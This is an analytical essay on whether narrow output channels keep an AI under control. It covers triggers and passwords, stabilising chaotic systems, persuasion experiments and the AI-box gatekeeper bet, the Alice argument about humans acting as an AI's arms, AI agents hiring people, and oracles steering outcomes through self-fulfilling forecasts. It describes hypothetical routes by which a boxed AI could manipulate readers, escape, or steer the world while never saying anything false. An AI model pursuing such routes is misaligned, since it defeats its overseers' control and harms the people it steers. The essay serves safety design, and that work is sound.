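Ten bits are enough to open a bicycle lock with three dials, which has 1,000 settings. A designer who tested the channel with random messages would probably see the lock stay shut hundreds of times in a row. But an AI that knows the combination opens it on the first attempt. This is consistent with the selection bound, because a random ten-bit message has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right one, and choosing the message can make success up to 1,024 times as likely.

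One reader objected that the password alone cannot explain the whole gain. Someone who steals the 40-bit login of a rich player in an online game can use everything that player owns, but only if they know something about how the game works. Counting that knowledge, the thief may have put in more bits than they got out. The reply was that the thief can play the game without knowing its source code, and that a little knowledge can have a disproportionate effect if the world is already set up to allow it. Another suspicion was that such set-ups have to be artificial. They usually are, but people have built many of them, including bank accounts, safes and office computers.

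Even without a password, a controller can gain more bits of control than it observes. In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) studied a controller whose pushes vary unpredictably in strength and sometimes go the wrong way, like an unlabelled tap that might make a shower hotter or colder. In one case, a single bit of advance information about each push helped the controller by slightly more than one bit, because half the time it revealed which way the push would go. Later bits helped by about one bit each. When the pushes were already more predictable, the first bit helped by less than one bit.

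### A bound that seems to rule this out

An older theorem seems to contradict the password example. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have removed blind. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to specify the system's state, so removing entropy means making the state less uncertain. In symbols:

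ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action the controller chooses. ΔH(closed) is the entropy a controller removes if it observes the system first, ΔH(open) is the most entropy a controller can remove without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the information the controller gathers.

The proof treats a controller, once it has observed the system, like a blind controller with less uncertainty about the starting state. Observing reduces that uncertainty by I(X; C) bits on average. The controller's action can then remove no more entropy than the best blind action could.

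Touchette and Lloyd give an example similar to the hall light, in which a device either flips a bit or leaves it alone. A controller can always set the bit to zero if it can read it, but otherwise it can't reduce the uncertainty about the bit's value. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they also consider a faulty sensor. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the sensor misreads it 11% of the time, the controller gathers half a bit of information and removes half a bit of entropy.

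The theorem and the password example are both correct, partly because they measure different things. The output is reliably zero with the wrong password and reliably the sender's chosen message with the right one. Because the output is about equally certain in both cases, knowing the password removes almost no entropy, even though it lets the sender choose among 2^1,000,000 outcomes.

The example can be changed so that entropy does fall. Suppose the output starts as a million random bits, and a wrong password leaves them unchanged. A sender who learns the password by observing only 50 bits can replace the whole output with known bits. The bound still holds, because Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the most entropy that any blind action could remove from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. In one such distribution, the password is certain to be the one the blind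 sender tries, so the blind sender also removes a million bits. The bound is therefore 1,000,050 bits, and the informed sender removes only a million.

The bound therefore gives little reassurance about an AI whose receiver would do something drastic if sent the right code, because the blind term already includes the drastic response.

### Receivers that expand a message

A short message can set off a complex plan because the receiver can supply most of the detail. A fire alarm sends one bit, and a thousand people leave the building by routes that someone planned years earlier.

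The shortest message an AI can send to get a plan carried out depends on the receiver. The length of that message is the plan's description length given the receiver. If the receiver already has a copy of the plan, the message only has to identify it, and if the receiver can look the plan up or work it out, the message only needs enough detail to make that possible.

In the foundation's case, a 40-page proposal might have 100,000 characters, which take up 800,000 bits in ordinary storage. The AI sends only ten bits to choose a proposal. The foundation then looks up the text, and the laboratory carries out the whole proposal.

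A computer can produce a long output from a short message. For example, an instruction to print the first million digits of pi takes fewer than 40 characters. A million digits generated by rolling a ten-sided die would almost certainly have no short description, so the sender would need about 3.3 million bits, however capable the receiver was.

An AI cannot convey just any plan this way, because the receiver determines which plans the permitted messages can refer to. The AI could prepare the receiver with earlier messages, for example by agreeing that "7" will stand for a certain scheme, but then the bits in those messages also count toward its output.

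### Harms that need many bits and harms that need few

Some harms require the AI to convey a large amount of information that the receiver doesn't have, such as the contents of a confidential database or the complete drawings for a new weapon that the receiver couldn't design. Limiting the number of bits the AI can output works well against these. Other harms only require an approval, a trigger or a choice between prepared plans, and the limit does almost nothing to prevent them.

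The difference is easy to see for an AI that gives the foundation one ten-bit answer a day:

| What the AI has to convey | Bits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a prepared plan | 1 | One answer |
| A choice among 1,024 prepared plans | 10 | One answer |
| A random 50-bit password | 50 | 5 days |
| A letter of 450 characters, in ordinary storage | 3,600 | About a year |
| A confidential file of 100 gigabytes | 800 billion | About 220 million years |

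You can't judge how much damage a message could do from its number of bits. The button that opens the floodgates sends a very short message, and the large file in the last row might be security footage of an empty car park.

Many of these messages can be shorter if the receiver is a capable AI. English is so predictable that a sender and receiver who share a good enough language model need only about one bit per character, so the letter would take 45 days instead of a year. The saving can be much larger for a design. Engineering drawings that fill ten megabytes would take about 22,000 years to send at ten bits a day. But if the receiver is an AI that can design machines, the sender can ask for a pump that moves ten litres a minute and fits in a shoebox. With the same compression, that request takes about six days. The pump won't match the drawings, but this doesn't matter if any working pump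 will do.

One reader of Wentworth's conjecture similarly argued that it takes relatively little further optimisation to turn a language model that merely continues text into a helpful assistant, because the model already has the abilities an assistant needs. A short message to such a model can select an ability that would have taken an enormous number of bits to build.

The sender can also save the receiver a great deal of work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 possible approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and each takes a month to try. Trying them all would take about 85 years. A ten-bit message identifying the right one reduces this to a month. The laboratory could have found the answer without the AI, but it might have taken decades.

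A more capable receiver can make do with shorter messages for some kinds of information, but not all. Intelligence alone does not let it work out a truly random password or the contents of private medical records it has never seen. Limits on the number of bits sent should therefore remain useful for protecting secrets, but become much less useful for keeping know-how from receivers that could develop it themselves.

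### Holding an unstable system steady

A trigger can start something large, but keeping control of it afterwards may take a steady supply of bits. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out how many. In their model, a controller tries to keep an error near zero:

X(n+1) = a × X(n) + Z(n) − U(n)

X(n) is the error at step n. At each step the system multiplies the error by a fixed factor a and adds random noise Z, and the controller subtracts a correction U. The controller can't see the error, so an observer who can see it sends the controller one of M possible messages per step. An AI that watched a system and sent corrections through a narrow channel would be in the observer's position.

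If the error grows by a factor of *a* at each step, the smallest number of possible messages, *M*, that can keep it from growing without limit is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one. If the error doubles at each step, the observer needs three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits per step. If it grows by any factor below two, two possible messages are enough, or one bit per step.

To see why one bit is too little when the error doubles at each step, suppose the error could be anywhere in a range 8 centimetres wide. The system doubles the range to 16 centimetres. One bit can identify which half the error is in, which brings the range back to 8, but noise makes it slightly wider. The same thing happens at every step, so the range keeps growing. A choice of three possible messages, instead of two, can cut 16 centimetres to just over 5, which leaves room for the noise.

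If the factor is 1.5 and the noise never exceeds 1 centimetre, one bit per step eventually keeps the error within 4 centimetres of zero. With a factor of 1.9, the best guarantee is 20 centimetres. This simple scheme would fail if the noise were occasionally much larger. Kostina and colleagues therefore use most of the bits to show whether the error is positive or negative, but every so often they use one to show whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error again.

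Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. If the error is multiplied by a at each step, it doubles log2(a) times per step, and the controller must receive more than that many bits per step on average. Ranade and Sahai explain this by writing the error as a binary number. Each doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so a digit that was too small to matter becomes large enough to matter. The controller has to learn that digit to cancel it, and the next doubling makes another digit matter.

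If the errors in a system double every hour, an observer has to send more than 24 bits a day to hold it steady. An AI limited to ten bits a day cannot do this, however intelligent it is. Upsetting the system is much easier, just as a single push can knock over a broom that takes constant small corrections to balance on one hand.

### Small pushes in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until two almost identical starting points lead to completely different outcomes. In weather, the standard example, a single extra cough could in principle change where storms form weeks later. Almost any output of an AI can therefore have far-reaching effects, but so can a random output. To steer the weather, the AI would have to know how each possible output would change it.

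The data-rate limit also applies to chaotic systems. Touchette and Lloyd showed that keeping a chaotic system near a chosen point takes at least as many bits per step as its Lyapunov exponent, the average number of times that small differences double in a step. They later simulated a controller for the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaotic sequences. The controller kept the sequence close to a chosen value from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned immediately when they switched it off.

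With good forecasts, however, the pushes can be tiny. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used a famous three-variable model of chaos. Its state loops around two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times, and the goal was to keep it in one wing. The controller had only noisy measurements of the state, which it used to make three forecasts. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller pushed the system a little at each step until the next measurement. It chose the direction using the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

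Pushes of only about 3% of the typical measurement error could keep the system in one wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 loops. Random pushes were ineffective. Control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half loops, and was much more reliable when they covered four. Larger pushes did not always help.

Researchers have since tried similar methods on models closer to real weather. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme...* (2024) found that, in a simplified model of the atmosphere, pushes at fewer than three grid points could substantially weaken events so extreme that only one in 100,000 is worse.

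 The pushes in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme* were also small and intermittent.

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) then applied the method to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller used 100 slightly different forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. It mostly chose places about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. This weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which weakened the cyclone. Each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier proposal to cool the ocean would have had to treat about 100,000.

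The interventions covered small areas but were strong, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%. When the researchers restricted the controller to the smallest areas, the cyclone did not weaken. They do not claim that anyone could do this to a real storm.

The instructions would still fit in a fairly short message. The simulation divides the sea into squares 5 kilometres across, and the controller could choose among about 31,000 of them. Naming any 40 squares, which together cover 1,000 square kilometres, takes about 440 bits. Doing this every hour for 72 hours takes about 32,000 bits, roughly the size of a 4,000-character email. The receiver would have to supply everything else, including a fleet able to dry out the air over a different patch of ocean every hour.

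Good forecasts separate current research on weather modification from earlier attempts. In 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into a cyclone named Esther, starting two decades of American experiments that never confirmed a robust effect. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) searches for useful interventions with forecasting models that learn from data, because conventional weather models need too much computing to test many interventions quickly. If such searches work, they will make it easier to choose a small intervention that has the intended effect.

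Even good control of one region doesn't last, though. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, considers a controller that tries to make the weather in a small region follow a chosen course while the rest of the atmosphere does as it likes. Errors outside the region grow exponentially and flow in. The time before the error inside exceeds its starting level is roughly:

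T ≈ (1/λ) × log( (γ + λ) × E(in) / (b × E(out)) )

Here γ is how quickly the controller reduces errors inside the region, λ is how quickly errors grow outside it, and b is how strongly the outside affects the inside. E(in) and E(out) are the initial errors inside and outside the region, where an error is the difference between the actual weather and the chosen course. Because γ is inside the logarithm, doubling the strength of an already strong controller adds only about as much time as the outside errors take to double.

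Sawada tested this in a chaotic model, with a target region covering about 0.4% of the area. Strong enough controls applied across the whole model brought all of it onto the chosen course. The same controls applied only in the target region worked only briefly. How long they worked varied widely across 100 test cases, and they tended to work longer when the chosen course differed from the natural one mainly inside the region.

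The range of a forecast also grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, forecasting one more day ahead requires halving the initial error, and forecasting ten more days requires measurements 1,024 times as precise. A more intelligent AI might make much better use of the measurements it has, but it cannot work out the position of air that nobody has measured.

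These limits apply to an AI that has to supply every correction itself, but a receiver that shares its aim can supply them instead. After the foundation funds a proposal, the laboratory's staff notice when an experiment fails, order new parts and try again. They make thousands of corrections that the AI neither sends nor needs to foresee, so a ten-bit choice can lead quite reliably to a result years later, provided the laboratory was already trying to achieve it.

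## Text that passes through human readers

A laboratory that wants its project to succeed will correct its own mistakes, but most people who read an AI's output don't start out sharing the AI's aim. They may disagree with the text, misunderstand it or forget it. The text can still lead them to act in three ways. The AI may persuade a reader to do something. It may give instructions for a plan that the reader wants to carry out but doesn't fully understand. Or the reader may follow its advice out of habit, as many drivers follow a satnav.

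### A bet about a gatekeeper

Early debates about boxed AIs were often about persuasion, because an AI that can only talk might talk someone into releasing it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a bet Yudkowsky once made about this. He played the AI in a private chat, and another person played the gatekeeper, who would lose $20 by letting him out. The gatekeeper let him out and paid. Yudkowsky says he didn't cheat by, for example, offering the gatekeeper $21.

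This game and others like it became known as the AI-box experiment, but they are weak evidence. Because the chat was private, outsiders can't tell which argument worked or whether it would work on other people. The players also volunteered, and people who volunteer to argue with a pretend superintelligence may be unusually open to its arguments. Letting the AI out cost this gatekeeper $20, whereas a real gatekeeper might believe that people would die. A loss for Yudkowsky would also have been weak evidence, since a superintelligence might be more persuasive than he is.

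### Conversations that change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of persuasion experiments since then. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with one of 19 language models. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The models, instructed to argue for a particular position, moved people an average of 9.4 percentage points towards it, compared with a control group.

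Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

A conversation with an AI was more persuasive than a single message. Reading 200 words by an AI moved people by about seven points, and talking to the same model moved them by ten or eleven. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and asking the model to supply facts and evidence helped more. However, the most persuasive models became less accurate when they supplied them. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

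One of the experiments also suggests how much a few bits of selection can add. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Picking one of 12 takes about 3.6 bits, or about 25 bits over a conversation with seven replies. For the open-source models, selection increased the effect by 2.3 points. The candidate replies all came from the same model following the same prompt, so the gain might have been larger if they had differed more.

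### From opinions to actions

People often change their minds without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty. They counted a signature only if the person submitted a name and email address on a separate website. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

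Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the conversations' effect on opinions had almost no correlation with their effect on petition signing. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most and increased signing the least, though still by 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from existing supporters.

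An AI may therefore need to influence people much less to get them to act than to change their minds. Supporters who haven't signed a petition already share its aim and need only a reason to act now. But signing takes a minute and costs nothing, so the results may not apply to actions that are expensive, dangerous or illegal.

The same research group also tested real donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked to an AI, and others to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

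When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In their other experiments, the AI's effect on political attitudes also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. However, people who later regret a donation usually don't get the money back. A change of mind that lasts a week can have permanent effects if the person votes, signs a contract or sends a payment during that week.

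### Slowing the AI down

These experiments also directly tested an output restriction. In text conversations about UK policies, the AI had moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. But its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

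Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, to about that of debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Restricting the channel reduced the AI's influence, but by much less than it reduced the text. The AI wrote about 80% fewer words per reply and kept roughly 70% of its effect. It could still write about 350 words over a conversation. Even with good compression, that is around 2,000 bits, enough for 200 of the foundation's ten-bit answers.

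A limit as tight as the foundation's would rule out this kind of persuasion. If the foundation follows a recommendation without reasons, it does so because it already trusts the AI.

### A hidden persuader in everyday use

Most of these studies paid people to have a persuasive conversation that few would seek out themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

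For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a scale combining three questions, the shift was statistically significant but tiny. The single open conversation shifted support for the payment by 21 points.

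One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added suggested questions and economic news to the home page. The mentions also had little effect on the people who saw them. Each mention averaged around 50 words in the middle of a conversation about something else, compared with about 200 words in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings saw the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but their views changed no more.

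The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, before its effect could fade. Fading probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because even among people who had a natural opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the hidden persuasion had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

Some users also noticed the bias. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but then more users would notice the bias and outside auditors would find it more easily.

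The chatbot's effect was small because of how people used it and how little attention they paid to its asides, not because its channel was narrow. It could write anything in more than 92,000 conversations. Limits that depend on users' behavior are useful, but a designer can't count on them the way they can count on a cap of ten bits. Users might start to discuss politics with chatbots more often, for example. A small shift can also matter if it reaches enough people. If the estimate of one point were right and applied to ten million voters, it would change 100,000 votes.

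### The Alice argument

An AI may not need to persuade anyone if people have already decided to do what it suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Its developers hope it will give her the plans for a technology that no human could have invented. To build the technology, Alice has to do many things whose purpose she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she is then, in effect, the AI's arms and legs.

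Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but their argument doesn't depend on this, though people often think it does. Alice might be impossible to manipulate, refusing every request to release the AI and doubting everything it says about itself. She would still order the parts and assemble them, because she wants the machine and only the AI can design it.

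Suppose the machine is a water purifier. Alice can test whether the water comes out clean, but she can't test for everything else the purifier might do, because she would have to think of each possibility first. The AI can influence whatever she doesn't check, such as what the filter sheds into the water after five years of use. The size of the effects depends on what Alice can build and how many people drink the water.

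The argument is strongest when the plan is beyond human understanding. It has much less force if Alice could have worked out the AI's suggestion herself in a month, because she can then follow the reasoning and question any step that serves no purpose. The argument also requires that the AI can send enough information to give instructions. In the foundation's case, people wrote all 1,024 proposals, so the laboratory knows what it is building and why, even if nobody knows why the AI picked that project. If the AI could add a proposal of its own, the laboratory might be in Alice's position.

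Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that any channel wide enough to be useful is unsafe, but Alice's case is a problem for designers even if that claim is false.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Alice also has to be able to do what the AI tells her. A beginner may follow a complete and correct recipe for puff pastry and still fail to make it rise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI instructions help beginners with physical work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned about half to a group that could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models.

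The tasks followed the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

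The AI gave plenty of advice, but much of it was hard to use or wrong. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. For the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the other group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

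The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

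The models also date from mid-2025. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5, all without the usual safety filters. They got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks of the study. Developers have since released several newer generations, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, though better advice alone would not give a beginner manual skill.

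The reader's skill therefore limits both how large a restricted AI's effects can be and how precisely the AI can steer them. An untrained reader may be unable to carry out even a perfect plan, and the AI can't predict exactly where the attempt will go wrong. Someone like Alice, whose employer chose her for the job, would be much more capable than most of the people in the trial. She could also describe what went wrong and ask what to do next, which would give the AI a chance to correct her errors.

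### Hired hands

An AI whose readers lack a skill might be able to pay someone who has it. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) describes a new platform that lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Agents can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol standard. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, tasks can include inspecting a shop, collecting a package or documenting an event, and an escrow service holds the payment.

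The company advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. A profile only shows that someone signed up, so this number is weak evidence of how many jobs agents have paid for. Because people can also post tasks, even a count of completed jobs would not show how many came from an AI.

Still, the service makes it easy to imagine Alice's position as an ordinary job. Someone who collects a package for $30 doesn't need to share the customer's aim, know what is inside or find the customer persuasive. Couriers have always worked this way, but the customer may now be a program that can divide a plan among people who each see only one errand.

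When an AI hires people, its budget matters more than how much text it can send. With $100, it can hire a few people for small errands, however persuasive its messages are. With $1 million, it could hire experts for months. Workers can also refuse, ask questions or report a suspicious request, especially if the job is dangerous or obviously illegal. A text-only AI with no access to money would first have to convince someone to pay, and the donation experiment involved only £1.

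### Advice taken by habit

Many people already ask AI for advice. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among American adults under 30, 20% turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

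Based on these figures, advice from AI could affect a very large number of people, but they don't measure how many people follow it. The 68% includes people who have asked a chatbot for advice only once and people who ask every day about small things such as what to wear. In the United States, Canada and the UK, only 20% of the young people in the Gallup survey used AI daily, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey could not establish whether either caused the other.

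Reliance also varies with the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Users asked its model Claude for a recommendation on how to vote in only about one in 10,000 American conversations. People may be much more willing to accept a chatbot's recommendation for headphones.

A shopping experiment gives an idea of how far an assistant can steer such choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products was sponsored, secretly or openly, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored product 20% of the time. When a chatbot only put these products first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it also tried to persuade people, 55.5% did, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and participants knew the chatbot would promote some items. The share fell to 40.7%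 when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intention.

This steers an individual shopper quite weakly. Raising the probability from 26.8% to 55.5% amounts to only about a quarter of a bit of optimisation, although a single paragraph of sales talk can contain hundreds of bits. The rest is lost because people have their own tastes, budgets and moods, so nobody could rely on the chatbot to make a particular person buy a particular kettle.

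Across a million shoppers, much of this noise cancels out. If they decide independently and behave like the people in the experiment, about 268,000 would choose a sponsored product without persuasion and 555,000 with it, give or take a thousand. The chatbot can therefore control the total very precisely, even though it still can't control who buys the product.

A very short message can steer a large group. Suppose an AI's only output is the name of one of five kettles, which is about 2.3 bits of information, and a shop then tells its sales chatbots to promote that kettle. The chatbots do all the persuading, but the AI's choice determines which manufacturer gains hundreds of thousands of sales.

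Something similar can happen without any persuasion if many people take advice from the same model. When a thousand tourists ask a thousand locals where to eat, the locals' mistakes and preferences partly balance out. If the tourists all ask one chatbot and it names the same restaurant each time, they will all queue there.

People can still change their minds about an adviser. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI thought it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions doesn't by itself mean losing control, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. But people have to notice bad advice before they can use either. In the debating experiments, whether listeners thought they were being lied to had almost nothing to do with whether the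 speaker, AI or human, made false claims.

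## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change what people do even if it contains no advice or argument. Suppose an AI's only output is a number, the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If a newspaper prints 90%, many customers will rush to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If it prints 10%, most of them will leave their money where it is. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts once people act on it.

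Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the readers of such a newspaper a formula. If it prints the probability p, the real probability of a run becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Printing 0.3 makes the real probability about 0.25, so the forecast is wrong once people have reacted to it. Only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning that they are still exactly correct after people have acted on them, because each makes one of the brackets zero.

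### Whether a public forecast can be right

Social scientists were arguing about such forecasts long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that nobody could correctly predict social events in public. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. Elections pose the same problem, because some voters join the side that forecasts favour and others rally to the underdog. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in his work on election forecasts, answered Morgenstern by proving that a correct public forecast can exist. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2020 and named it "performative prediction".

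For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The resulting probability always lies between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

If the curve does jump, there may be no such point. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam when drivers use it as usual and a 20% chance when they avoid it, and they avoid it whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%. Any forecast of 50% or more is then wrong because the real chance is 20%, and any lower forecast is wrong because the real chance is 80%.

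The proof also allows the curve to meet the diagonal several times, as it does for the bank. Multiple crossings are the more serious problem for an AI that answers questions.

### Choosing among honest answers

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, people put in so little money and effort that the probability is in fact 0.1. If it announces 0.9, the startup gets the money and the probability is 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also be accurate, but unstable, because if the oracle announces slightly less than 0.8, the actual probability is even lower than the one announced.

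All three answers are honest, but the choice among them, which takes less than two bits, decides whether the startup will probably fail or probably succeed. An oracle could use this freedom to favour some founders over others for years without anyone catching it in an error, because about 90% of the startups it rated at 0.9 would succeed, as would about 10% of those it rated at 0.1. It can therefore steer outcomes by choosing among self-consistent answers, even if it never says anything false.

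Forecasters are usually rewarded with a proper scoring rule, which gives an AI a reason to use this freedom. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe, but this only encourages honesty if the forecast doesn't affect the event. One such rule gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A self-consistent forecast of p then gets an average penalty of p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for the founder's 0.8 but only 0.09 for 0.1 or 0.9. The rule therefore rewards the AI for making the outcome more certain. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, the self-consistent answer with the best score is always the highest or lowest available.

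Often the AI can get a better score by being slightly wrong. In the bank example, if the AI predicts that a run is certain, the real probability becomes 94.6%. The average penalty is then 0.054, which is lower than for any of the three self-consistent answers and is the lowest possible. An AI that optimized only for its score would therefore predict a certain run, and its prediction would largely cause the run.

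Rubi and Johannes extend this worry in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Human life is fairly chaotic, so an oracle whose goal is for its forecasts to come true might prefer a world without people, or one where a hostile AI controls them.

A different scoring rule can help, but not much. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on how strongly the world reacts to the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But the stakes then vary so much that a human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

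They also describe a training method that doesn't reward influence. The forecaster treats the world's reaction to its last forecast as fixed, predicts the outcome under that reaction, and repeats. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.7 eventually rises to 0.9. Both end in an honest forecast that wasn't selected for its score. But whether the bank is likely to survive now depends on the starting forecast, which somebody has to choose.

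### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to make sure that the AI gains nothing from its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, also designed a "counterfactual oracle" that may give answers of any length. Asking it for a company's future profit would work like this:

1. The oracle gives its answer, o, which nobody reads yet.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. This happens only rarely, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure event.
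3. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the actual profit, F, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule. A simple choice for S is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. The average squared error is the variance of F plus the square of the gap between o and the average of F. The oracle can't change the variance or the average through o, because nobody reads o in the cases that are scored. Its best answer is therefore the average of F in those cases, which is the profit it expects if nobody sees the forecast.

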